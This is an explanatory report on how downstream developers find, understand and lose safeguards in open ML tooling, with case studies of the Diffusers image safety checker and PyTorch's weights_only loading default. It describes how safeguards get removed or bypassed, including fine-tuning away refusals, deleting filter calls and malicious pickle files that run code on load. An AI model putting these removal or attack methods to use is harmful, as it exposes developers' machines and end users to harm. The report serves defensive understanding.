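# How well downstream developers understand the safeguards in open machine learning libraries

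## Open models, their safeguards, and what it means to understand them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, whether or not the training data and code are public. Developers usually download these models from a model hub, a site where people publish them. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The upstream developer of a model or software library is whoever made and released it, and downstream developers are those who build software on it or train it further.

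Downstream developers inherit safeguards along with the models they use. A safeguard is any code, setting, training or document meant to stop a model or its files from causing harm. Safeguards are easy to overlook or misread. For example, when a content filter in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, replaces an image with a solid black picture, a developer may report a bug even though the filter worked as intended.

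Understanding safeguards matters more for open models than for closed ones. A company that serves a closed model runs the filters on its own machines, watches for misuse, and can patch or withdraw the model after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that none of these measures works reliably once anyone can modify the weights and pass them on. Whether a safeguard survives into a finished product then depends largely on the downstream developer, who can hardly maintain it without knowing it exists.

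### From download to product

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot for a shop's website and chooses Gemma 4, an open-weight model family from Google DeepMind. Its model card (the document published with a model that describes its uses, tests and limits) includes working code. Following it, the developer installs Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, and calls a function that downloads the model by name and loads it. Another function applies the chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact text format used in the model's training. The model then generates a reply. The code is a few dozen lines long, and the resulting chatbot has several safeguards but lacks several others.

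Some safeguards are in a model's weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the early training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models and later taught them to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Developers can see these refusals only in how the model behaves, not by reading its files. They can also lose this safeguard by mistyping a model's name. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 both as a plain pretrained model and as one trained further to follow instructions, which has the suffix "-it" in its name. Refusals usually come from the later training, so a developer who leaves off the suffix probably gets a model with much less of that safeguard.

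Google DeepMind ran its safety tests on Gemma 4 without filters and reports "minimal policy violations". Strictly, that result applies only to the weights as released, not to modified versions. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning (further training on new data) brought out harmful behaviour in models that were fairly safe as released, even though the fine-tuning was benign in some of them.

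The library adds its own safeguards. Its code determines how the program opens the downloaded file and whether Python files from the model's repository may run on the developer's machine. Many of these choices are each controlled by a single setting, with a default value that applies if the developer doesn't choose one. The example code for Gemma 4 sets no security options, so it uses the defaults.

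Filter models are separate models that read what goes into a model or comes out of it and flag harmful content. Google DeepMind offers a set of them on its *ShieldGemma 2* page and allows developers to fine-tune them; Meta has Llama Guard and OpenAI has gpt-oss-safeguard. Each is a separate download, and the Gemma 4 example code loads none of them. The filters also differ in what they provide by default. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper comparing several filters, notes that the nine-billion-parameter ShieldGemma targets four categories (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard is built to label content under whatever policy the developer supplies. It has no default policy, so the *AprielGuard* researchers had to write one before they could test it. Filters are also the easiest safeguard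 to remove, since anyone running the model can delete the line of code that calls them.

The text around the user's message is also a safeguard. A developer can use the system prompt, the instructions that come before that message, to tell the shop's chatbot to avoid medical questions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages when messages conflict, then the developer's, then the user's. The model receives these roles only as markers that the chat template writes into the text. A homemade template that merged the developer's rules with the customer's message would presumably remove the distinction. But OpenAI's stated reason for using the format properly is to get the best capabilities, and Google DeepMind adds that common libraries handle the template's complexities. A developer could easily finish the product without learning that the template affects safety.

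Safeguards also include documents and licences. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss both carry Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and OpenAI adds a usage policy for gpt-oss. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that documentation can convey information but cannot settle which uses are prohibited or who is responsible for them, and that some upstream developers wrote acceptable use policies in response. A document also protects only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Google DeepMind encourages developers to add content safeguards suited to their product, but this appears far down the Gemma 4 card. OpenAI says near the top of its own card that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections around the models it serves itself.

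### Saved files, deserialization and pickle

Loading a model can endanger the developer's own machine before the model produces any output. While a program runs, a model exists as objects in memory. Saving the model turns these objects into bytes in a file, and loading it turns the bytes back into objects, a process called deserialization.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to save models in PyTorch, one of the main machine learning libraries. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one after another to rebuild the object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* guide shows that the list for a plain piece of text is short and harmless. It tells Python to note the format version, put the text in memory, and stop. More complex objects need an instruction that imports a function or class by name and another that calls it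 with arguments that are also in the file. Pickle needs instructions like these because Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function.

By default, though, nothing limits which function a pickle file can call. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, supply a command, and put the ordinary model data after it. In Hugging Face's demonstration, loading such a file prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. If the command printed nothing, the developer would see the file load normally. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

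One defence is safetensors, a format Hugging Face created to store weights without any way to execute code. Hugging Face announced its move to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). Another defence is a restricted loader, which still reads pickle but blocks any function that is not on an approved list. Hubs also scan uploads. Hugging Face extracts the imports from each pickle file without running it and highlights suspicious ones, but tells users that the check is not foolproof and that the responsibility is theirs.

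Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues last measured its use. About 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and those repositories drew over 2.1 billion downloads a month. The download figure overstates exposure to pickle, because most of the downloads came from repositories that also held a safetensors copy, which developers may have loaded instead. Repositories with pickle alone accounted for over 400 million monthly downloads.

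Avoiding pickle does not by itself make loading safe. A model file may hold only the weights or the whole model, including its structure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that a developer who loads a weights-only file still has to trust whoever supplies the code for the model's structure. A whole-model file can be dangerous in any format. A file in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, has much the same problem as pickle if it names functions for the library to import and call. Some repositories also include Python files, which Transformers will run if the developer sets the trust_remote_code option.

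### Three tests of legibility

Legibility is how easily a downstream developer can find a safeguard, say what it covers and predict what changing it will do. A developer may succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others.

Finding a safeguard means being able to point to the line of code, setting, file or training step responsible, or knowing that there isn't one. The shop's developer, for example, should be able to say that no filter in the product blocks harassment and that only the model's trained behaviour prevents it.

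A developer who understands a safeguard can say what it covers and what it leaves out. Someone who adds ShieldGemma should know its four categories of harm and that leaked personal data is not one of them. A safe-loading option protects the computer from a malicious file but does not affect what the model later generates. A developer who thinks of both safeguards simply as "safety" has not understood what each one covers.

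How hard it is to predict the effect of a change depends mostly on the safeguard. The effect of deleting the call to a filter is obvious. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand polite customer-service conversations can weaken its refusals, but a developer would need to know some of the research to expect that, and nobody could say by how much without testing. In that case, it seems fair to say that a developer understands the safeguard if they know a test is necessary.

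None of this requires knowing how a safeguard works internally. People can use a filter well, for example, without knowing its architecture.

### Four outcomes

A developer can keep a safeguard but misconfigure it, so that it fails to protect the finished product. For example, if a developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a vague two-line policy, the filter will run on every message but may catch very little.

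Some developers understand a safeguard and remove it anyway. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deleting protective code as an option for malicious actors. But developers often knowingly remove safeguards for ordinary engineering reasons. Kellas and colleagues found library maintainers who had switched off PyTorch's restricted loader because it blocked models that their users wanted.

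Removal without understanding happens when a developer disables or weakens a safeguard without realizing it. Fine-tuning a model on customer-service conversations could have this effect, as could pasting in a setting from a forum answer to get rid of an error message.

The remaining possibility is that the developer believes in a safeguard that was never there. Someone who knows OpenAI's models from its hosted service and then downloads gpt-oss might well expect the same protections. A reassuring name can also create this false belief. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras, a library for building neural networks, silently ignored its safe_mode option when loading files in an older format, until the maintainers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

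The same line of code can lead to two of these outcomes for different people. The maintainers who switched off the restricted loader did so knowingly, but developers who call their library and never see that line may still assume that PyTorch's protection is in place.

Finished code may not show why a safeguard is missing. If a chatbot has no output filter, its developer may have deleted the filter on purpose, deleted it by accident, or assumed it came with the model. These cases need different remedies. A clearer warning may stop a developer from losing a safeguard by mistake, but it will do little to deter one who wants to remove it.

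### What each kind of evidence can show

Telling these outcomes apart takes evidence about what developers knew, and most of the evidence that exists is about something else.

Issue trackers, the public pages where people report problems with software, are the richest source of examples of confusion, but they can't be used to measure how common it is, because people post when something breaks. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for the names of two settings that let a repository's code run, and found more than 13,000 issues. They kept only issues with one of the names in the title, then sorted those by hand for relevance, which left 222. The two researchers who did the sorting agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is a sensible way to collect examples, but the share of those 222 issues that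 involve a particular problem doesn't tell us what share of developers have it. Trackers are even less useful for studying mistaken assumptions, because a developer who wrongly believes that a filter is running sees no error and has nothing to report.

Surveys can reach people who never post, but they measure beliefs, which may differ from conduct. Digregorio and colleagues recruited 62 people through social media and direct contact, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They showed participants short pieces of loading code and asked how comfortable they would be with each. They did not mention that the study was about security, which was a good precaution. The answers are evidence of what an option's name leads people to think, but not of which option they use at work under a deadline. The researchers call their findings "indicative rather than representative".

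Counts cover far more cases. Researchers can record how many of thousands of model cards discuss safety, which shows what upstream developers wrote but leaves open whether anyone read it. Hugging Face's page for one of the smaller Gemma 4 models showed 100,285 downloads in a month and 97 fine-tuned derivatives, but these figures don't show how many of those users read the page's advice about adding safeguards. Scans of public code can show that a developer turned a protection off, but not whether the developer understood what it did. Experiments come closer to measuring understanding, because a researcher can change one warning or one option name and observe what people do next, though usually on a task the researcher invented.

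## The image safety checker in Hugging Face Diffusers

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that generates images from text prompts. Diffusers runs it through a pipeline, which bundles the model with the other components needed to produce an image. For the early versions of Stable Diffusion, one of those components is a safety checker, a small separate model that examines each generated image and replaces any it flags with a solid black one. The checker's weights went online on 22 August 2022, according to the commit history of *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022) by CompVis, the research group that published the first Stable Diffusion models.

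The checker's code is public and short, but developers have misjudged what it covers, why it blacked out an image, and whether it was running.

### How the checker works

The checker uses only the finished picture, not the prompt. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, to convert the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts like a position on a map. Pictures and phrases with related meanings lie close together on this map.

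The checker then measures how close the picture is to each of 17 stored concepts, which are also embeddings. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a picture x and a concept c:

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (|x| |c|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. Each concept has its own threshold t, and the checker gives the picture a score for each concept:

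score = cos(x, c) − t + a

Here a is an adjustment that normally equals zero. The checker flags the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero.

Three more "special care" concepts, each with its own threshold, control the adjustment *a*. A match with one of them raises *a* to 0.01, which makes the checker slightly stricter about the 17 ordinary concepts, but never flags a picture by itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a picture's similarity to an ordinary concept is 0.195 and that concept's threshold is 0.200. The score is 0.195 − 0.200 = −0.005, so the checker doesn't flag the picture for this concept. If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the checker adds 0.010 to the score, which raises it to 0.005, and blacks out the picture.

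*Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis) reproduces the original code for this last step. The code overwrites every flagged picture with zeros, which display as black. It then logs a message that begins "Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images" (NSFW means "not safe for work"), with a suggestion to try a different prompt or seed, the number that fixes the random starting point. The pipeline also returns a true or false value for each picture.

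Parts of the code can mislead a careful reader, as seen in *IllusionDiffusion3 / safety_checker.py*, a copy that the Hugging Face user AP123 uploaded for another project. The function that computes cosine similarity is named cosine_distance, so a developer who trusts the name will read the test backwards. The main routine rounds scores to three decimal places, but a second routine, for models in the ONNX format, does not. If an image's score exceeds a threshold by 0.0004, the main routine therefore passes the image, while the ONNX routine turns it black.

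A more important difference is that the main routine in AP123's copy returns the flags but, unlike the original, does not alter the images. A developer who reused this file and ignored the flags would run the safety checker on every image without blocking any.

### Concepts without names

A developer who reads the whole file still cannot tell what the 17 concepts are. The code creates 17 vectors filled with ones as placeholders, and the real values come with the downloaded weights, without labels. More than two years after the checker's release, *DiffGuard* (2024), a paper proposing a different filter, still criticized the lack of documentation identifying the blocked concepts.

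The omission was deliberate. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed model card text saying that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". That reasoning makes some sense for a website whose visitors can't change the code, but much less for a model that people run on their own machines, where they can remove the whole filter. The secrecy mostly affects developers who want to keep the filter and need to know what else to add.

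By the end of 2022, Rando, Paleka and colleagues had worked out that the filter targets sexual content and ignores violence and gore, as they reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They called the filter "obfuscated and poorly documented" and argued that developers of future models should publish and document their safety measures in full.

The checker doesn't disclose which concepts it screens for or which of them an image triggered. It records a score for every concept and notes which scores exceeded their thresholds, but it returns only a yes or no. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, got a black square while trying to make a picture of dolphins. Boykis concluded that the picture's embedding most likely happened to lie near one of the sexual concepts. Finding out which one would have required modifying the library, and the result would have been only a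 number between 0 and 16 identifying the concept.

A developer can find this safeguard easily and predict what deleting it will do. The remaining test of legibility is whether the developer can say what the safeguard covers, and its creators made that hard on purpose.

### Descriptions broader than the filter

Other people have guessed at what the checker detects. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, part of a programming book, says that it keeps out "NSFW, violent, or unsafe content". MindSpore Lab's *stable diffusion safe*, part of a version of the Diffusers documentation for another machine learning framework, says that the checker estimates whether images "could be considered offensive or harmful". Bumblebee's *safety_checker.ex*, a translation of the checker into another programming language, describes its purpose as "detecting unsafe image content". A developer of a children's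 picture-book app could read any of these and reasonably believe that the checker would catch a bloody battle scene.

Reading the checker's own documentation would not correct that belief. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* says the checker is for identifying NSFW images. Its sections on training data, testing data, metrics and results contain only the words "More information needed". The card also says developers should use the checker with Diffusers and not with Transformers, but its sample code imports the checker from Transformers.

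The accuracy figures in the card are for CLIP. They come from a passage about bias that quotes OpenAI's tests of how well CLIP classified faces by gender, race and age. PromptLayer's *stable diffusion safety checker* page lists those percentages among the checker's "Core Capabilities", including over 96% accuracy in gender classification. The checker only produces a flag and can't classify anyone's gender.

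Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) give better figures in *UnsafeBench*. They gathered about 10,000 real and AI-generated images, labelled them by hand as safe or unsafe, and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. They scored the Stable Diffusion checker only on sexual content, one of the 11 categories. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

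| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |

The table shows F1 scores on sexual content for the four dedicated classifiers that cover it. The checker did best overall, so its reputation for uselessness seems undeserved, at least for sexual content. But it did clearly worse on AI-generated images, the only kind it checks in a Stable Diffusion pipeline. MultiHeaded, which was trained on such images, scored higher on them. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since the UnsafeBench annotators agreed only moderately on what was unsafe (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47).

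Researchers still use the checker to label images as unsafe. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe image generation, the checker marked 2.43% of 7.94 million training images as unsafe. ShieldGemma marked 1.72% of the same images, and LlamaGuard-3 marked 12.76%. These rates differ so much that a claim that images "passed a safety filter" means little unless the reader knows which filter was used and what it is meant to detect.

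### Black images and their causes

Many complaints concern harmless pictures. One participant in an online deep learning course run by fast.ai was training a model on photos of a toy cat. The checker flagged a picture of the toy flying a plane, according to the thread *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of a dataset generated from ordinary dictionary-style terms. At least one flag, for the term "System Clock", was clearly a mistake. The 1.76% isn't a false-positive rate, because the dataset also contained some explicit terms. The checker didn't catch everything those terms produced.

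In *getting a black image in the inference widget*, clem reported that a model's preview page had produced a black picture. The respondent blamed the "rather overactive NSFW filter" and advised trying again, but offered no evidence that the filter was responsible.

A black picture can also mean that generation failed. In *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, the user pventura1976 ran Hugging Face's tutorial and got the NSFW message for every prompt, including the tutorial's own example, an astronaut riding a horse. The user decided the filter was "too aggressive", disabled it in the code and closed the discussion. A later reply pointed to a known fault that made Stable Diffusion produce solid green images on one series of graphics cards unless the user changed the numerical precision.

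Kelmeilia, in *Very strict NSFW censor*, had the same problem with almost the same prompt. After reading an older thread, Kelmeilia suspected that a faulty green picture was triggering the filter, and switched the filter off. This explanation fits the code. The pipeline converts its output to ordinary pixels before passing it to the checker, so a failed generation arrives as a plain rectangle. The checker doesn't test whether the image is valid, so CLIP embeds the rectangle as it would any other picture.

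Other people still got black images after switching the filter off. In fast.ai's *Lesson 10 official topic*, a developer with a modest graphics card turned off the checker through the supported setting, then by installing a modified version of the library, then by editing the library's files. The flag disappeared, but the pictures stayed black. Another participant eventually suggested that a limitation of the card was the cause. In *Creation of Images from Text-Prompt (Customized Training)*, a developer tried to disable the checker on a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model family that came without one. A warning about an "invalid value" during the conversion to pixels was a better clue to the cause, as it suggests that the model's output contained values that were not valid numbers.

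Using a black rectangle for blocked images made these mistakes likely, because broken images are often black too and the log message gives only one explanation. An image with the words "blocked by the content filter" would have taken no extra work, and anyone whose output was black with the filter off could have told a broken image from a blocked one.

Some complaints come from developers' own mistakes. In December 2022, db0 (2022) opened a discussion titled "This model is egregiously inaccurate" and withdrew it the same day, commenting, "I was indeed using it wrong."

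### The supported off switch

The toy-cat developer disabled the checker by editing the installed library so that the pipeline skipped the check and reported "False", meaning no NSFW content, for every image. Any program that relied on that field would have treated unchecked images as free of NSFW content.

In October 2022 a post in fast.ai's *Lesson 9 official topic* announced a cleaner method. Diffusers 0.5.1, released the day before, let developers leave out the checker with a single setting when loading the model. The result field then reads "None", which at least differs from a clean result. The post limited this advice to experiments and research, asked readers not to use the setting in "production services, demos or anything facing the public", and added that they might be breaching the licence they had accepted.

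Someone who followed only the official announcements could have missed the change. The entry for 0.5.1 in Hugging Face's *Releases* mentions only a bug fix for the checker in Flax, an alternative to PyTorch. A changelog collected by Safety CLI lists the option to turn the checker off as "Give more customizable options for safety checker".

Diffusers also prints a warning when a developer switches the checker off. Kelmeilia mentioned it in passing ("this of course brings a warning") and was mainly worried about the faulty images. A safety reminder probably seems irrelevant to someone who believes the filter is blocking a picture of an astronaut on a horse.

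The licence requirements were less clear than the reminder implied. The text natolambert proposed for the model card describes use with the checker as the model's "intended use", which is weaker than an obligation. According to the forum post, a developer only "might" be in breach. Stable Diffusion 2 was then released without a checker under a related licence, openrail++, so its upstream developer evidently didn't consider this filter essential to responsible release. A downstream developer would have had to read the specific model's licence to find out whether a public product needed a filter and whether it had to be this one.

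Developers had no supported way to keep the detection but change the response. In a GitHub issue preserved in Lightrun's *Allow safety checker pipeline configuration that returns boolean array*, one developer asked for a setting that would return the flags without blacking out the images. The developer cited Reddit, which covers adult images until the user clicks through. The proposal would have kept black images as the default.

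The issue drew 30 comments. A Hugging Face employee agreed that the company should build and maintain something of the kind, and said the black-image approach came out of discussions with Stability AI, the company closely associated with Stable Diffusion. The employee wrote that Hugging Face didn't have enough engineers with "free time" for more nuanced work and would want Stability AI's agreement to any change. Another commenter asked why Stability AI had a say at all.

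Officially, developers could only turn the filter on or off, so some people wrote their own alternative. One developer in the *Lesson 10 official topic* thread built an image server that kept the filter on by default and replaced each flagged picture with one of a teddy bear running through a field. That developer clearly understood the safeguard. Others who wanted a click-through screen may well have turned the filter off when they found that the library didn't offer one.

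Later examples made turning off the safety checker look routine. The release notes in *pypi diffusers 0.17.0* show how to load a type of add-on file, and the sample code also turns off the checker, although the demonstration has nothing to do with safety. A developer who copied the code would have disabled the filter without deciding to.

### Good reasons to remove the checker

Some research is impossible with the checker on. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which presents a method for steering Stable Diffusion away from unwanted content during generation, left the checker out of its experiments because the checker's "high false positive rate" would have spoiled comparisons of subtle changes between pictures. It measured inappropriate content with two other classifiers instead. The paper also described the checker as suitable for warning users and for keeping inappropriate pictures off a screen.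 This seems right, since a false alarm means one more click for a casual user but a missing picture in a research dataset.

If a filter confuses certain subjects with nudity, it will repeatedly remove images of them, so the gaps in the output won't be random either. Medical illustration is likely to be affected, because many legitimate medical pictures show unclothed bodies. A developer producing such pictures could follow the advice in the log message and spend a long time changing prompts and seeds without getting a usable set of images.

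The safety checker can cause a similar problem in training. DreamBooth trains a model to depict a new subject from a few photographs. It also uses generated pictures of the wider category so that the model can still depict other members of it. According to Hugging Face's release notes, Diffusers stopped running the safety check on those generated pictures in version 0.7.0. The notes don't include a reason, but training on a black square labelled "a photo of a dog" would presumably make the model worse at depicting dogs.

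In all of these cases, nobody outside the project sees the unfiltered pictures. The same is true of Packt's advice to switch off the checker temporarily "in the test stage", but only if somebody remembers to switch it back on, and nothing in the finished product would show that they had forgotten.

### Models that came without a checker

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. Its Diffusers pipeline had no safety checker, and the library would normally have warned about that. On 24 November, a Diffusers maintainer removed the warning from two of the model's repositories. The two changes, *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker* (patrickvonplaten, 2022) and *Disabable safety checker warning*, each added two lines and deleted one, and neither had a description.

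A developer could move from version 1 to version 2 and lose the output filter without seeing any message about it. The developer had done nothing wrong, and the code ran normally. There is a fair argument for not showing a warning, since a message about a disabled filter makes little sense to someone who hasn't disabled anything, and people soon ignore a warning that appears every time.

The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a different safeguard, filtering sexual content and nudity out of the training data. *Safe Latent Diffusion* compares it with the earlier version on thousands of prompts collected from a public gallery, with ten pictures for each prompt. For prompts in the sexual category, the share of pictures judged inappropriate fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. Across all categories it rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.40. The filtering worked much better on a test using prompts such as "Japanese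 body", where the figure fell from 0.36 to 0.12. One of the two classifiers used for the gallery figures tends to flag unobjectionable pictures, so the true share for the sexual category was probably below 0.29. Still, data filtering reduced sexual output without eliminating it, and it did not replace a check on the finished picture.

Some developers noticed the gap. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, one asked how to turn the checker on and which packages to install. The answer was to load the old checker separately and attach it to the pipeline by hand.

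Another developer in the thread copied that code, generated some very explicit images, and got "None" in the result field instead of a list of flags, with no error message. It took several exchanges to trace the problem to an old version of Diffusers, 0.9.0, and upgrading to 0.13.1 fixed it. Python treats "None" like "False" in a simple yes-or-no test, so a program that only checked whether the pipeline had detected anything would have let every image through. This developer found the fault only by testing the filter on images it should have caught.

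The last person to post ran a start-up that generated large numbers of images. They asked how much time the checker would add, because they couldn't afford to experiment, but nobody answered.

The same question came up with SDXL, Stability AI's larger successor model. One developer in *SDXL Safety Checker* asked whether a checker for it was "out yet", apparently expecting the library to provide one. The reply confirmed that the SDXL pipeline didn't include the earlier checker and supplied code for running it separately. By default, that code returns the original images along with the flags, so the developer has to write the step that blocks flagged images. Someone used to the old behaviour could paste in the code, see no black images, and assume that none had been flagged.

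Hosted services add to the confusion. Replicate's *Safety checking* page says that SDXL and Flux, an image model from Black Forest Labs, "include a safety checker" against nudity, violence and other unsafe content. Replicate turns the checker on for predictions made through its website. A developer who tried SDXL there and then ran it in Diffusers would have no checker. They would also have been told that the checker covers violence, which the original Diffusers checker does not.

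Some downstream projects have restored the protection themselves. In May 2024, rickstaa (2024) added a safety check to the part of a project that runs image models, made it the default, and had it notify users about NSFW images. It is unknown how many projects have done this. *Investigating toxicity and Bias in stable diffusion text-to-image models* tested a selection of the most popular Stable Diffusion models from Hugging Face and Civitai, another model hub, and found that none refused harmful prompts. Unlike the chat models described earlier, these models have no trained refusals, so without a filter, little prevents them from producing harmful images except whatever the upstream developer did to the training data.

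By late 2026 Diffusers had moved on to other model families. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists Qwen-Image 2.1 as new in version 0.41.0, on 6 October, and FLUX.3 Image Klein and Bria Fibo 2.0 as new in version 0.42.0, on 23 October. The notes describe image editing, transparent backgrounds, memory use and a component that expands short prompts into detailed captions, but they don't mention an output filter for any of the three models. Release notes don't list every part of a pipeline, so this doesn't prove that the filters are missing. Developers who think to check can look at the components that the pipeline loads.

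## PyTorch's change to safer model loading

Diffusers had its safety checker on by default from the start, and developers looked for ways to switch it off. PyTorch's restricted loader, by contrast, was optional for more than two years before PyTorch made it the default. Files that had always loaded then began to fail, and developers who had never heard of the option had to decide whether to keep it, often with only an error message to guide them.

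The option is weights_only, a setting of torch.load, the function that opens files saved with PyTorch.

### What weights_only permits and blocks

When weights_only is False, torch.load reads a file with Python's ordinary pickle module, which imports and calls any function named in the file. When it is True, PyTorch uses its own version of pickle, which can't import anything named in the file and accepts only functions and classes on an approved list. In PyTorch's *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, the change that introduced the option, the list covered simple values such as numbers and text, containers such as lists and dictionaries, and a few PyTorch types, most importantly tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights.

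That is enough to load a state dict, a dictionary that pairs the name of each parameter with its tensor. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends saving only the state dict and rebuilding the model's structure from code. But torch.save can store almost any Python object, and many developers have saved whole models, configuration objects, or other data alongside the weights.

Suppose a developer saves two files from one training run. The first holds only the state dict and loads under either setting. The second also holds the model's best accuracy score, a number created by NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. To rebuild that number, pickle has to call a NumPy function. With `weights_only=False`, Python imports and calls the function, and the developer notices nothing. With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch stops with an error because the function isn't on the list.

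PyTorch's restricted loader refuses whatever it doesn't recognize, without checking whether it is malicious. An accuracy score and a command that steals passwords can therefore fail at the same step. A developer who gets the error knows that the file contains something unfamiliar, but not whether it is dangerous.

### From option to default

PyTorch 1.13 introduced the weights_only setting, with False as the default. Kellas and colleagues date its introduction to November 2022. From version 2.4, developers who left the setting alone got a long warning that a malicious file could run code and that the default would change. The warning recommended True for any file the developer didn't fully control.

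Many people who saw this warning had not written the line of code that caused it. One user of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, posted the warning in *About Whisper open source and "weights_only=False"*. The warning referred to a line in Whisper's code. In a forum thread titled *Warning*, a user of the translation program LibreTranslate reported that the message appeared in the log during every translation. It came from Stanza, a language-processing library that LibreTranslate uses. Neither user could have followed the recommendation without editing someone else's software.

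PyTorch changed its default for loading models in its development builds in November 2024. In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent attack on a training cluster, in which a ByteDance intern had planted code in saved models. Under the new default, plain state dicts would load as before, whole models would fail to load, and files with NumPy arrays or other extra objects would need the developer's approval.

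The change reached everyone else with the stable release of version 2.6 on 29 January 2025. In its announcement, PyTorch (2025) called it "an important security improvement" that broke compatibility with earlier versions, but gave it two sentences in a long post about speed and hardware support. A developer who upgraded for those improvements could easily have first learned of the new default from the error message.

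### The error message

stoneMason101, a developer using version 2.6, posted the full error message in *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*. It begins "Weights only load failed", which is accurate but puzzling to someone who never asked for a weights-only load. This is followed by the reassurance "This file can still be loaded" and two options, to use only "if you trust the source of the checkpoint" (the saved copy of the model).

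The first option listed is to set weights_only to False. According to the message, this "will likely succeed, but it can result in arbitrary code execution", meaning the file could run any program on the developer's machine. The message then repeats the condition: "Do it only if you got the file from a trusted source."

The warning is accurate and unusually frank. But a developer with a broken program is looking for a fix, and the message describes one that "will likely succeed" and takes one short edit. Judging whether the file's source is trusted takes more thought, because the message doesn't explain what makes a source trusted. The developer has to decide whether a popular Hugging Face account or a university lab's web page qualifies. A library maintainer can't really make that decision, because users will load files the maintainer has never seen.

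With the other option, the developer keeps weights_only at True and approves the part of the file that caused the error. The error message identifies that part, in this case numpy.core.multiarray._reconstruct, and includes a line of code for adding it to the approved list "if you trust this class/function".

Approving a function requires a different judgement from trusting a file's source. The developer has to consider what the function could do if a stranger chose its inputs, and few people know NumPy's internals well enough to say. A mistake is less dangerous, though, because approving one harmless-looking function lets the file use only that function, while setting `weights_only` to `False` lets it use any function in Python.

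Approving types can also be slow. The loader stops at the first type it doesn't recognize, so a file with five unrecognized types can produce five errors, one after another. PyTorch has a function that lists them all at once, but the error message doesn't mention it. PyTorch also warns that the list can miss types that the file builds while loading, including some from NumPy.

stoneMason101 had already approved the exact function named in the message and still got the error. The person who replied found this strange and wondered whether NumPy had renamed one of its internal modules between the version that saved the file and the version loading it. Another developer, RS, in *Exception when calling fit()*, was trying out NeuralProphet, a forecasting library, and found that the list of types needing approval kept growing. RS asked several AI chatbots, got no good answer, and moved to other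 libraries.

Some users also misunderstood the setting itself. In the Hugging Face discussion *XTTS V2 no longer works*, about a speech model, one user wrote that the new version required "something like weights_only=True instead of using torch.load()". This is backwards, because `weights_only=True` was the new default and caused the failure. The same user had pasted the error into ChatGPT, which correctly replied that PyTorch was now blocking the model's configuration object.

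### How projects responded

Several contributors took the first option for a whole project, using pull requests (proposed code changes). In AudioCraft, Meta's library for generating audio, aiknownc proposed adding weights_only=False to every torch.load call except one that already specified True. aiknownc said the new default made loading fail for the AudioGen models. In fairseq, Meta's library for speech and text models, vviitani-amd proposed the same change so that the code would work "in the same way as previously".

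In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, ahmetozer27 proposed the change for Bark, Suno's speech model, and pasted in PyTorch's error message as the explanation, including its warning about code execution. The title called the problem an AttributeError, but the pasted message was for a different error.

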